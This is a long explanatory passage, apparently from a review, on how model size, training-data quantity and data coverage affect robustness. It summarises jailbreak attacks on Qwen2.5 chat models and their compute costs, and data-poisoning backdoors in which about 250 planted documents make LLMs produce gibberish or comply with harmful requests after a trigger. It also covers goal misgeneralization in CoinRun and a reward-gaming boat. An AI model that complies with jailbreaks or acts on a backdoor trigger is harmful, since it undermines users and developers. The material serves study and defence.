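The ten Pythia models allow a cleaner test of size. For each task, Howe and colleagues trained every model on the same 20,000 labelled examples, with three passes through the data. Four of the six tasks use ordinary text: spotting spam, deciding whether a film review is positive, choosing the more helpful of two assistant replies, and choosing the more harmless of two. In the other two tasks, which are artificial, the model checks whether two passwords match or decides which of two words is longer. The attacks add a short string of mostly meaningless tokens to the text. The attacker picks these tokens at random or searches for ones that push the model towards the wrong answer.

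Before adversarial training, the effect of size depended on the task. On film reviews, the main search attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On word length, size made no visible difference.

All three tasks are narrow and have two possible answers, a short objective and the same number of examples, so none of those properties explains the contrast. Accuracy on unattacked text doesn't explain it either. Between the smallest and the largest model, it rose from 86% to 96% on film reviews and from 88% to 96% on word length, but the larger models became harder to fool only on film reviews. Howe and colleagues say it would be interesting to test how a task's complexity affects robustness.

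The attack's strength varied by task. The search ran for ten steps on film reviews and spam but only two on word length, because the researchers wanted to avoid success rates near 0% or 100%. Readers can therefore compare model sizes within a task, but the raw rates don't show whether one task is safer than another.

The law of robustness does little to explain these results. Even the smallest Pythia model has about 380 parameters for each labelled example, so the task data alone don't obviously require a larger model. The law also concerns small changes in a continuous space, while an attack on text swaps whole tokens.

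In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models seemed harder to fool on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam and not clearly on helpfulness. Howe and colleagues didn't test the family on the password and word-length tasks. Comparing the two families can't isolate the effect of size, because Qwen2.5 also learned from far more text, much of it written by larger models.

The amount of training text may confound comparisons even within Qwen2.5. Its developers haven't published how much they used for each size, but Howe and colleagues estimate 18 trillion tokens for the smallest model and 10.5 trillion for the others. If that is right, any benefit from the extra text would make the smallest model more robust than its size alone would, and hide part of the larger models' advantage.

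### Fewer examples but more computation

Howe and colleagues then adversarially trained the models. In each round they attacked the model, added 200 attacked examples to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the clean data. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. With further rounds it fell below 5% for models of every size.

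Larger models needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation. The computation needed to process a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the largest Pythia model uses about 1,500 times as much per token as the smallest. If the largest model needed only a tenth of the examples, its training would still use 150 times as much computation. Whether a small model is easier to make robust therefore depends on whether computation or attacked examples are scarcer.

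Part of the large models' saving may come from starting ahead. Howe and colleagues found that models of all sizes improved at similar rates, and that large models that started with an advantage kept it but did not increase it.

Size also affected how well the training carried over to other attacks. When the attacker put the extra tokens near the end of the text instead of at the very end, the large models kept most of their new robustness. Small models improved more slowly, and some stopped improving. No model reliably resisted tokens placed at the beginning. However, small models gained more than large ones from training against random tokens only, which cut their failure rate under the stronger search attack from above 95% to below 75%. The researchers suspect that small models simply learned that odd strings can appear at the end, and that large models needed harder examples to improve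 on what they already did.

Howe and colleagues found that, at every model size they tested, attacks succeeded more often if attacker and defender both doubled their computation. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and the researchers suggest that the defender might eventually come out ahead if the trend continues. This extrapolates from classifiers with at most 11.6 billion parameters.

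### What an attack costs

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured how much work an attacker had to do, which a success rate doesn't show, by counting arithmetic operations. They tried to get the chat versions of Qwen2.5 with about 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters to comply with 200 harmful requests. One attack used the model's gradients to search for a string of tokens. Another put the request into ready-made templates, and a third had a separate language model rewrite it after each failure. Each attack had up to ten tries.

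| Attack | Operations needed to succeed on half the requests (trillions): 0.5B, 3B, 7B | Success within ten tries: 0.5B, 3B, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 20, 174, 400 | 99%, 81%, 73% |
| Templates | 8, 13, 23 | 99%, 98%, 94% |
| Rewriting by another model | 16, 34, 39 | 99%, 97%, 97% |

The compute needed for the gradient search rose 20-fold while the model grew about 15-fold. Much of this increase would have occurred even if the larger models had been just as easy to fool, because every step of the search runs the target model more than a hundred times, and a larger model takes more compute to run. The fall in the success rate from 99% to 73% is better evidence that the larger models were harder to fool, because it doesn't depend on the compute used per step. For template attacks, compute rose only 2.8-fold and the success rate barely fell. An attacker who can choose the method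 would use templates, which take less compute.

Ehghaghi and colleagues describe the training method as constant across the three sizes, but the estimates of Qwen2.5's training data suggest that the amount of text varied. Comparing the 3-billion and 7-billion models is more reliable, since both probably saw about the same amount. Between those two, the gradient search's success rate fell by eight percentage points and the templates' rate fell by four, while the rewriting attack's rate did not fall.

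Training made a bigger difference than size. Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested four versions of Tulu 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, from successive stages of its training. The gradient search succeeded on every request against the first version, which had learned only to predict text. It succeeded on 31% after the model had learned from example conversations. Two later stages, meant to improve its answers further, brought the rate back up to 52% and then 54%. The drop from the first version to the second was 69 points, compared with 26 points for the 15-fold increase in size.

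An attacker can also use a small model to attack a larger one. Strings that the search found on the 0.5-billion-parameter model worked on 15% of requests to a separate 8-billion-parameter model. The search needed only the compute to run the small model, but the success rate soon levelled off and stayed well below half.

### Small networks that can be checked exhaustively

Small size can make it possible to prove that a model has a given property, which is a clear benefit. Testing covers only the inputs that someone tries, but formal verification can prove that a property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in a region. This is easy for a linear model. Its Lipschitz constant is the length of its weight vector, and dividing an input's margin by that length gives the exact distance to the nearest input that the model would classify differently.

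Neural networks are harder to check because their units make the function nonlinear. Each of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues checked in 2017 has 300 units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Once each unit is assigned one of these two behaviors, the whole network becomes linear, and standard methods can determine whether any input in that case breaks the rule. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 10⁹⁰. Their program, Reluplex, splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary, and it rules out many combinations at once by calculating the range of values that can reach a unit. Katz and colleagues used it to prove, for instance, that several of the networks never give certain kinds of wrong advice when the other aircraft is within a specified range of positions and speeds.

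The same method found the input at which one network disagreed with the table it was meant to copy. That network was as small as the others, so its size hadn't prevented the fault. Small size only allowed the researchers to find the fault and to know that there was none in the other cases.

These checks were feasible because the networks have few inputs and a narrow task, as well as few parameters. Each network has about 13,000 parameters but takes only five numbers as input. The system uses seven quantities, and the designers trained a separate network for each combination of values of the other two. The task is also narrow enough for an engineer to write down what counts as wrong advice. A language model of the same size would be no easier to verify for helpfulness, because nobody can state helpfulness as a formula.

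Katz and colleagues also showed that checking such properties is NP-complete, which means that the worst-case running time of every known method grows exponentially with the number of units. Some checks timed out even on the aircraft networks. Newer tools can handle much larger image classifiers by calculating bounds on many cases together, but they usually prove much narrower properties, such as that no small change to one particular photograph alters the answer.

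Bounds on the Lipschitz constant could in principle cover all inputs at once. The simplest method multiplies together the most that each layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. For ten layers that can each triple a difference, the product is about 59,000. The network's true constant may be far smaller, because the input that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. More and colleagues note that a tight value is still difficult to compute for a deep network, so much of the work relies on looser bounds and approximations. Randomised smoothing instead adds random noise to many copies of an input and combines the model's answers. It can give guarantees for large networks, but Wu and colleagues point out that these guarantees weaken as the number of input dimensions grows.

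## Does a larger training set make a model more robust?

A larger training set usually makes a model harder to fool, provided the designer also trains it against attacks. Without that training, a model can learn from ten times as many images and still have no resistance. According to the law of robustness, extra examples make a small model less robust because they add more noise for it to memorise. But examples also carry information about the task, and a model seems to need more of this information to withstand attacks than to be accurate. A large training set gives much less protection when the attacker can add documents to it.

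### Enough data for accuracy

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, compared the two needs in a problem simple enough to solve on paper. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d numbers given by

x = yθ + σg

Here θ is the centre of the positive class, −θ is the centre of the negative class, g is random noise from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), and σ sets the size of the noise. θ has length √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1. The learner has to estimate θ from examples. The attacker may change each of the d numbers in an example by up to ε.

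If the noise σ is at most a small multiple of d^(1/4), a single example is enough for 99% accuracy. A number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough for 99% accuracy under attack. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that, when the noise is of order d^(1/4), no learning method does much better than guessing under attack with fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples. The number of examples needed for robustness therefore grows roughly with √d, while one remains enough for accuracy.

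Suppose d is 1,000,000, as in a one-megapixel black-and-white photograph. Suppose also that every entry of θ is +1 or −1, σ is 19, and ε is 0.25, so the attacker can move each number by an eighth of the gap between the two centres. The learner multiplies each training example by its label, averages the results, and uses the average as the weights of a linear classifier. The figures below come from the formula for this classifier's error.

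| Training examples | Typical score for the correct class | Typical loss of score under attack | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 ± 360,000 | 3,800,000 | 99.7% | About 0% |
| 25 | 1,000,000 ± 75,000 | 780,000 | Almost 100% | 99.8% |

With one training example, each weight is the correct +1 or −1 plus an error that is typically about 19 times as large. These errors do little harm on an ordinary input because they are unrelated to the input's noise, so their effects mostly cancel out across a million numbers while the small correct parts add up. An attacker who knows the weights can shift every number in the harmful direction, which makes the effects of the errors add up too. Averaging 25 examples makes the errors five times smaller, too small for the attacker to exploit.

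The table describes one learning method, and the lower bound for all methods is too loose to rule out much at this size. But the proof of that bound shows why neither a better method nor a larger model can avoid the problem when d is large enough. After only a few examples, the learner's best estimate of each entry of θ is close to zero. An attacker can shift new examples from both classes towards the midpoint by that small estimate, which leaves the learner no information to tell the classes apart. Because the shift doesn't depend on the classifier, the bound also covers a distribution shift in which the class centres move by that amount.

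Whether robustness requires more data depends on the kind of input. Schmidt and colleagues also studied a problem in which every number is exactly +1 or −1 before the attack. A classifier that first rounds each number to the nearer value undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. Linear classifiers that don't round still need many more. The handwritten digits in MNIST are nearly black and white, and adding a fixed rounding layer greatly reduced the number of training images a network needed to be robust, even though the layer lowered the network's capacity. The same layer made no noticeable difference on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

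In experiments on subsets of three image collections, networks consistently needed more examples to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach the same accuracy without an attack. On a collection of over 600,000 photographs of house numbers, accuracy without an attack stopped improving well before accuracy under attack did. At each training-set size, the researchers reported the best result over several training settings and, in some cases, network sizes, so their curves don't show how one fixed model responds to more data.

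The gap was widest on CIFAR-10. A network trained against attacks on all 50,000 training images classified nearly all of them correctly under attack. On new images, it was right only 47% of the time under attack. Its accuracy on new images without an attack was 87%, which alone would have given a designer little reason to collect more data.

### Extra images without labels

Labelled images are expensive, but researchers found that most of the extra examples needed for robustness don't need human labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10 and used it to label 500,000 similar images from a larger collection. They then used both sets to train a new network to resist attacks. Its robust accuracy was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for the same training method on the original images alone.

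When Carmon and colleagues trained a network on the same enlarged set without attacking it during training, it classified 96.4% of ordinary test images correctly and none under attack. The extra images made the network more robust only when used with adversarial training, which taught it to give the same answer for an image and its altered versions. Learning to do this requires many images, but their labels can contain errors.

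An experiment on the house-number photographs directly tested how much the labels matter. With 73,000 labelled images, robust accuracy was 75.3%. Adding 531,000 images with machine-made labels raised it to 86.0%, and using the true labels for those images raised it only to 86.4%. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), a concurrent independent study, similarly found that unlabelled images gave over 95% of the benefit of the same number of labelled ones.

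### Diminishing returns

On CIFAR-10, the first 100,000 unlabelled images gave Carmon and colleagues about half the benefit of all 500,000. They warn that the best training settings varied with the amount of data, which makes the trend hard to measure. Later researchers used image generators to make far larger training sets. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained eight network sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They fitted the results with

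L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where L is the loss under attack, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. More images shrink only the middle term. Better images reduce both B and E, the loss that would remain with unlimited images and parameters.

The formula helped Bartoldson and colleagues use their computation more efficiently. The previous best network had 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of about 70.7%. With the same amount of computation, a network of 79 million parameters reached 71.6%, because it could be trained on more images. Their best network was trained on 500 million images and reached 73.7%. This is about 11 points above Carmon and colleagues' result, with roughly 900 times as many images, but the newer network was also larger and was tested against a different set of attacks.

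Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolate the formula to predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. They estimate that reaching that level by scaling alone would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available. Part of the limit comes from the test itself, because some attacks changed the picture so much that it no longer showed the labelled object. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network, and often misread them too. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, human accuracy would be about 90.5%. Three team members are a small sample, but the agreement with the formula's prediction is suggestive.

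In the runs behind the formula, a network was trained on almost every image only once, so more images also meant more training steps. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) helps separate the two on CIFAR-10. When the researchers kept the images fixed and trained for longer, robust accuracy levelled off, so extra steps can't replace extra images indefinitely. Adding images kept helping, but by less and less unless the network also grew. These networks had a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 by design, and the researchers counted an image towards robust accuracy only if they could prove that no small change to it would alter the answer.

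*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. On average, a tenfold increase in data was associated with a drop of about 3.2 percentage points in the attack success rate, and a tenfold increase in parameters with a drop of about 13.4 points. The models also differ in design and training method, so the comparison between data and size is confounded. Many of the "attacks" were random changes, masks, image corruptions or changes of artistic style that were not tailored to the model, so the results measure robustness to distribution shift more than adversarial robustness.

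More data can make an adversarially trained model worse on ordinary inputs. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) found that as the training set grew, accuracy on unattacked test data could rise, fall, or fall for a while before improving again.

### A few hundred bad documents

All of these experiments assume that the attacker can change only the inputs a model receives in use. But developers of language models collect much of their training text from the public web, where an attacker can also plant documents. Such data poisoning can create a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave when a particular phrase appears but otherwise work normally. Many people assumed that a large amount of clean text would dilute a few bad documents, so earlier experiments expressed the attacker's contribution as a percentage of the training set, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that percentage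 is an enormous amount of text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, which used half of the models, each learned from about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The researchers put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and trained three models for each combination of settings. The poisoned documents were meant to create a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase.

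The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The 13-billion-parameter models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter models, yet backdooring them took no more poisoned documents. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, about 600 times less than 0.1%.

Model size and training-set size grew together in the main comparison, so the extra clean text might have weakened the poison while the larger models learned more from each poisoned document, cancelling out the effect. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. With model size fixed, a fourfold change in clean text had little effect on the attack's success. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model, when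 they trained a chat model with 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

Dilution probably fails because the trigger hardly ever appears in clean text, so even billions of clean documents contain little that contradicts the poisoned ones. In the two-Gaussian problem, one mislabelled example among a million would barely move the weights, because every example contributes equally to an average. But a neural network can learn a separate response to a rare phrase without changing its behaviour elsewhere. The backdoored models behaved normally without the trigger, so a test on ordinary inputs would not have revealed the backdoor.

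The result means we can't assume that a larger training set is harder to attack. If anything, it is easier, because it offers more places to plant the same few hundred documents. The result doesn't show that scattered, accidental errors are equally dangerous, since those errors don't consistently teach the model the same thing. It also doesn't weaken the evidence that more images help adversarial training, because that evidence concerns attacks on a model's inputs, not on its training set.

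Developers can still try to keep poisoned documents out, or to find and remove a backdoor after training. Souly and colleagues trained a model with a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, and the backdoor gradually weakened when they continued training on clean text alone. They tested only a few simple behaviours, and more complicated ones may require more poisoned documents. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant.

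## Does it matter more what the training data cover?

What the training data cover usually matters more for robustness to distribution shift than how many examples there are. Two training sets of the same size can produce models that perform very differently under new conditions, and doubling a training set can leave a model just as sensitive to a shift as before. The examples have to vary in the particular respect that will change when the model is used, and a set of millions of examples may not vary in that respect.

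### Why CLIP coped better with unfamiliar pictures

CLIP is an image model that OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their captions from the web. It learned to match each image with its caption, so it can classify a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a duck". ImageNetV2 is a newer set of test photographs that researchers gathered by closely following ImageNet's original procedure. Most models trained on ImageNet's standard set of 1.2 million labelled photographs are about 12 percentage points less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on the original test set, while CLIP models lose about 6 points.

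CLIP differs from ImageNet models in several ways, so comparing them can't show which difference explains CLIP's robustness. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined five possible causes in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They measured effective robustness, which compares a model's accuracy after a distribution shift with that of ordinary models that were equally accurate before it. OpenAI had already found that a CLIP model's size did not affect its effective robustness.

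| Possible cause | Evidence | Effect on effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training images | Earlier studies that removed training images at random | None |
| Captions during training | CLIP models and ordinary classifiers trained on the same 463,622 ImageNet photographs | Little or none |
| Wording of the phrases used in testing | Over a hundred variations on one trained model | None, once lower accuracy is allowed for |
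| Training loss that matches pairs | Several methods with such a loss, trained on ImageNet | Little or none |
| Choice of training images | Training on another photo collection, YFCC, instead of ImageNet | Clear improvement |

To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the titles, descriptions and tags that Flickr users had originally given to photographs in ImageNet. A CLIP model trained on the photographs with this text was no more robust than a classifier trained on the same photographs with plain labels.

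They also removed most of the language from YFCC, a training set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images that did make CLIP robust. They took a network that had learned from the images alone and trained it further on the 1.7 million images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. The resulting model had similar effective robustness to a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for the CLIP model.

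Fang and colleagues conclude that a more diverse set of training images explains nearly all of CLIP's advantage. Their experiments support the role of the images better than the role of diversity, which they did not measure. Much of ImageNet also comes from Flickr, so the two collections differ mainly in which photographs they include, and that difference could affect robustness for several reasons. The evidence on training-set size is also indirect, because it comes from earlier studies of other models.

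Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, tested size more directly. They trained CLIP models of the same design on six collections of 5 million to 15 million captioned images. No collection was best for every shift. Training on Shutterstock stock photos gave the best results on sketches, and training on images from Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on objects in unusual positions and surroundings.

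They then mixed YFCC with LAION, a collection taken from web pages. A model trained on 7.5 million images from each had effective robustness between that of a model trained on 15 million YFCC images and that of one trained on 15 million LAION images. Training on all 30 million images gave almost the same result as the 15-million mixture. On artworks and other renditions, where LAION was the better source, adding 15 million YFCC images to the 15 million LAION images therefore reduced effective robustness.

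The share of LAION images mattered much more here than their number. Souly and colleagues found the reverse for poisoned documents, probably because clean text has little effect on what a model learns about a rare trigger phrase, whereas all the images in a collection shape the same visual features.

Training on more images of the same kind usually raises a model's accuracy both before and after a shift, but it doesn't make the model more accurate after the shift than other models that had the same accuracy before it.

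### Which images made the difference

The choice of images could explain CLIP's robustness if its training set contained the test images or near copies of them. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested this by removing the training images that most resembled the test sets. Models trained on the remaining images lost little accuracy and were still far more robust than ImageNet models.

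That procedure removed copies of particular sketches but left others in place. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) labelled thousands of images by hand and trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions such as drawings and paintings. They estimate that renditions make up about 1% of ImageNet, about 14% of a version of LAION with 200 million images, and still about 12% of the set from the 2023 study.

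Mayilvahanan and colleagues then built a training set of 57 million images that contained only photographs. CLIP models trained on it did much worse on renditions than models trained on the same number of unfiltered images. The photographs covered an enormous range of subjects, but this did little to prepare the models for drawings. The researchers conclude that CLIP's apparent ability to handle unfamiliar styles came largely from having seen those styles in training.

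Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) varied the styles of the training images in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* while keeping the model, the training process and the approximate number of images the same. They tested whether CLIP could recognise sketches of certain objects after training on photographs of those objects and on various other pictures. In each test, the model chose from a list of possible objects.

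| Training images | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs, plus sketches of other objects on the list | 19.2% |
| Photographs, plus sketches of objects not on the list | 27.1% |
| Photographs and four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Photographs and four other styles, plus sketches of other objects on the list | 28.1% |
| Photographs and four other styles, plus sketches of objects not on the list | 36.9% |
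| Photographs and all five styles, including sketches of the tested objects | 44.3% |

Training on clip art, paintings and other non-photographic styles helped with sketches even when the training set contained no sketches. This confirms that variety of style matters, and it qualifies the conclusion that CLIP handles only styles it has seen. The result still fell short of 44.3%, so the other styles only partly made up for the missing sketches.

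Adding sketches of the wrong objects did not help and could slightly lower accuracy. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model learned a shortcut, assuming that a new sketch probably shows one of a certain group of objects because every sketch in training did. Sketches of objects outside the list didn't encourage that mistake in the test, and they raised accuracy by about eight points or more.

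The failure was more extreme with rough doodles. A model trained on a wide mixture of styles recognised 50.7% of doodles when its training data included doodles of the same objects, but 1.7% when the data included those objects only in other styles. Kempf and colleagues found that the network processed doodles somewhat separately from other pictures, which may be why its training on the objects in other styles didn't carry over.

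A count of sketches in a training set would miss these problems. *Coverage-aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts* (2026) expresses the reason as a formula:

overall share of a feature = Σ (share of class y in the data × share of class y's images that have the feature)

The sum runs over all classes, so it doesn't show how sketches are divided among them. Suppose half the images show cats, half show dogs, and 10% of all the images are sketches. The total is the same whether sketches make up 10% of the images of each animal or 20% of the cat images and none of the dog images, but only the first set covers sketches of dogs.

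Kempf and colleagues also correct Fang and colleagues on one point. When they repeated the experiments with ordinary classifiers, variety of style helped these models too, but CLIP was consistently more robust. They suggest that rich captions may explain the difference. Language may therefore contribute something, although the images seem to matter more.

### More levels with the same amount of play

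In reinforcement learning, an experimenter can let an agent play the same few game levels repeatedly or a new level each time, which changes coverage but not the amount of experience. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced a game called CoinRun for this purpose. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin at the right end, avoiding monsters and other obstacles. A program generates as many levels as the experimenter wants.

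Each agent trained for 256 million steps. An agent with 100 levels spent an average of 2.56 million steps on each. An agent with an unlimited supply played about 2 million levels and rarely, if ever, saw one twice. Cobbe and colleagues then tested the agents on new levels from the same generator. They used two networks, a three-layer one from earlier work on Atari games and a deeper one called IMPALA.

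| Distinct training levels | Three-layer network: training levels solved | Three-layer network: new levels solved | IMPALA: training levels solved | IMPALA: new levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 72.5% | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

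An agent trained on 100 levels could master them almost perfectly and still fail on a third of new ones. More training steps on the same levels would have given it more practice but little new information.

The benefit of extra levels also depended on the network. After training on 100 levels, the two networks did equally well on new levels, but after training on 4,000, IMPALA was ahead by more than 17 points. The networks differ in design as well as depth, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size. When trained on 500 levels, a larger version of IMPALA, with more layers and twice as many channels in each, did better on new levels than the original. Increasing the network's size further brought diminishing returns.

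Every task was narrow, but the number of levels an agent needed varied widely between games. In a maze game, an agent trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of those but 87% of new ones. The gap closed only at about 128,000 mazes. In a harder version of CoinRun with many coins, agents trained on more levels eventually scored higher even on their own training levels. Cobbe and colleagues think the larger sets helped because they included more levels of suitable difficulty to learn from.

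These experiments measured performance on new levels of the same kind, which is a milder test than a distribution shift. The coin was at the right end of every CoinRun level, in both training and testing.

### When the coin moves

Cobbe and colleagues later included CoinRun in Procgen, a suite of games with generated levels that other researchers could adapt. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues used the Procgen version to find out what an agent learns when the coin never moves.

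Researchers trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right end of the level. The agent learned to avoid the obstacles and reach the coin reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

To check more closely what the agent had learned to pursue, the researchers made the end wall passable in some levels. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, so it had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall where the coin used to be. The part of the network that predicted future reward also gave about the same predictions whether or not a coin was visible.

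Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. Moving it in 2% of levels, or about 2,000 out of 100,000, greatly reduced the failure, and moving it in more levels reduced it further. They counted deaths and getting stuck separately, so they could tell an agent that couldn't play from one that played well towards the wrong goal.

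The share of coins an agent collects can be misleading, because it may run into some by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment in which the coin is always at the end of the level during training. Their agent collected the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels, but a simple program that always moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.5%. The agent's skill at avoiding obstacles could explain the small difference. In at least one level, the agent kept jumping against the end wall with the coin in view behind it.

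In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found that an agent trained with coins spread across only the rightmost fifth of each level could find them anywhere. This was enough variation to make going to the end an unreliable way to earn the reward. More variation was needed in a maze, where an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese near the top-right corner kept relying on the location until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

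Sometimes even a person couldn't tell from the training data what the goal is. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, which left unclear whether colour or shape mattered. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time.

### Why this isn't specification gaming

The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal even though its reward was short and correct. It was rewarded for reaching the coin, which is what the designer wanted. The task was also narrow, and 100,000 training levels should have been plenty, since 16,000 had been enough for IMPALA to play new levels about as well as familiar ones.

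The boat that circled the lagoon scored very well on the reward it was given, but an agent that runs past the coin earns nothing under the reward it was trained on, so it would have done better by pursuing the stated objective. Making that objective longer or more precise wouldn't have helped, because "reach the coin" and "reach the end" required the same actions in every training level.

The CoinRun agent needed different training levels with the same reward, whereas the boat needed a different reward. One could count the training levels as part of the specification and say that the designer specified the goal badly by never moving the coin. That is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but it obscures whether the reward or the levels need to change.

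### How rare the informative levels can be

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how many levels must distinguish the right goal from the wrong one. Suppose a mouse in a maze should find cheese, which is in the top-left corner in all but a fraction α of the training levels. If rewards are scaled so that the best possible result in a level is at most 1, a mouse that always goes to the corner does perfectly when the cheese is there and loses at most 1 in each of the other levels. Its average loss is therefore at most α.

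Training never finds exactly the best policy. If it can stop at any policy whose average score is within ε of the best, it can accept the mouse that ignores the cheese whenever α is no larger than ε, for example when α is 1% and ε is 2%. Adding levels doesn't change this if α stays the same. Training could therefore produce such a policy, but other features of the training might still favour the right goal.

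Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied α from 0.001% to 10% in three small maze games, and also tried 0% and 100%. Ordinary training generated new levels throughout, so agents didn't run out of distinct mazes. But in two of the games they learned the wrong goal until α reached about 10%. In the third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough to prevent this. Training for much longer helped slightly in that game.

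In CoinRun, a 2% share of informative levels was enough. Two of these games needed more and the third needed less, so no single share is safe for every game. In the main experiments, the number of informative levels rose with their share because total training was fixed. The longer runs come closest to separating the two, since they supplied more informative levels at the same share. The improvement was small, which suggests that the share matters more than the number.

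The researchers also tested methods that choose levels by regret, the gap between the agent's score and the highest achievable score. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so these methods give it more of those levels. In the cheese game, all of the methods worked when only 1% of the generated levels were informative. The best one worked at every share above zero that they tested, but it needed a program that calculated the highest achievable score in each level. When it had to estimate that score from play, it did worse than ordinary training in a game about collecting keys and opening chests.

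Neither Langosco and colleagues nor Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the size of the network, so their results don't show whether a larger model would need fewer informative levels to learn the right goal or would just get better at pursuing the wrong one.

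## Are systems built for one narrow task harder to break?

A narrow task does not by itself make a system hard to break. The Go program KataGo has a narrow task, a short and correct objective and an enormous amount of training data, and it plays far better than any human. Yet researchers have trained opponents that reliably beat it but lose to human amateurs. Narrow systems can also fail without an opponent. For example, a network that reads chest X-rays may rely on cues that don't carry over to another hospital. Neither example includes a comparison with a broader system. A few studies compare networks trained on one task with networks trained on several, but their results conflict on whether the extra tasks help.

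### How the opponents learned to beat KataGo

KataGo learns by playing against itself, which gives it a chance to find and correct its own weaknesses. In idealised versions of self-play, the players provably arrive at a strategy that nobody can exploit. Wang and colleagues tested how far this holds in practice by training a second network, the adversary, against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to see which moves it favoured, but had no access to the network's parameters. It started from random parameters and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained adversary would lose nearly every game against the full program, so the researchers started with an early version of KataGo and switched to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

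The first adversary needed 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead, by getting it to pass too early. The adversary then passed too, ending the game. KataGo seemed to control most of the board, but a few stray enemy stones stopped that territory from counting under the rules it had trained on. When the researchers prohibited KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

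Training a new adversary against the protected version took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo and produced a different strategy. The new adversary lets KataGo build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

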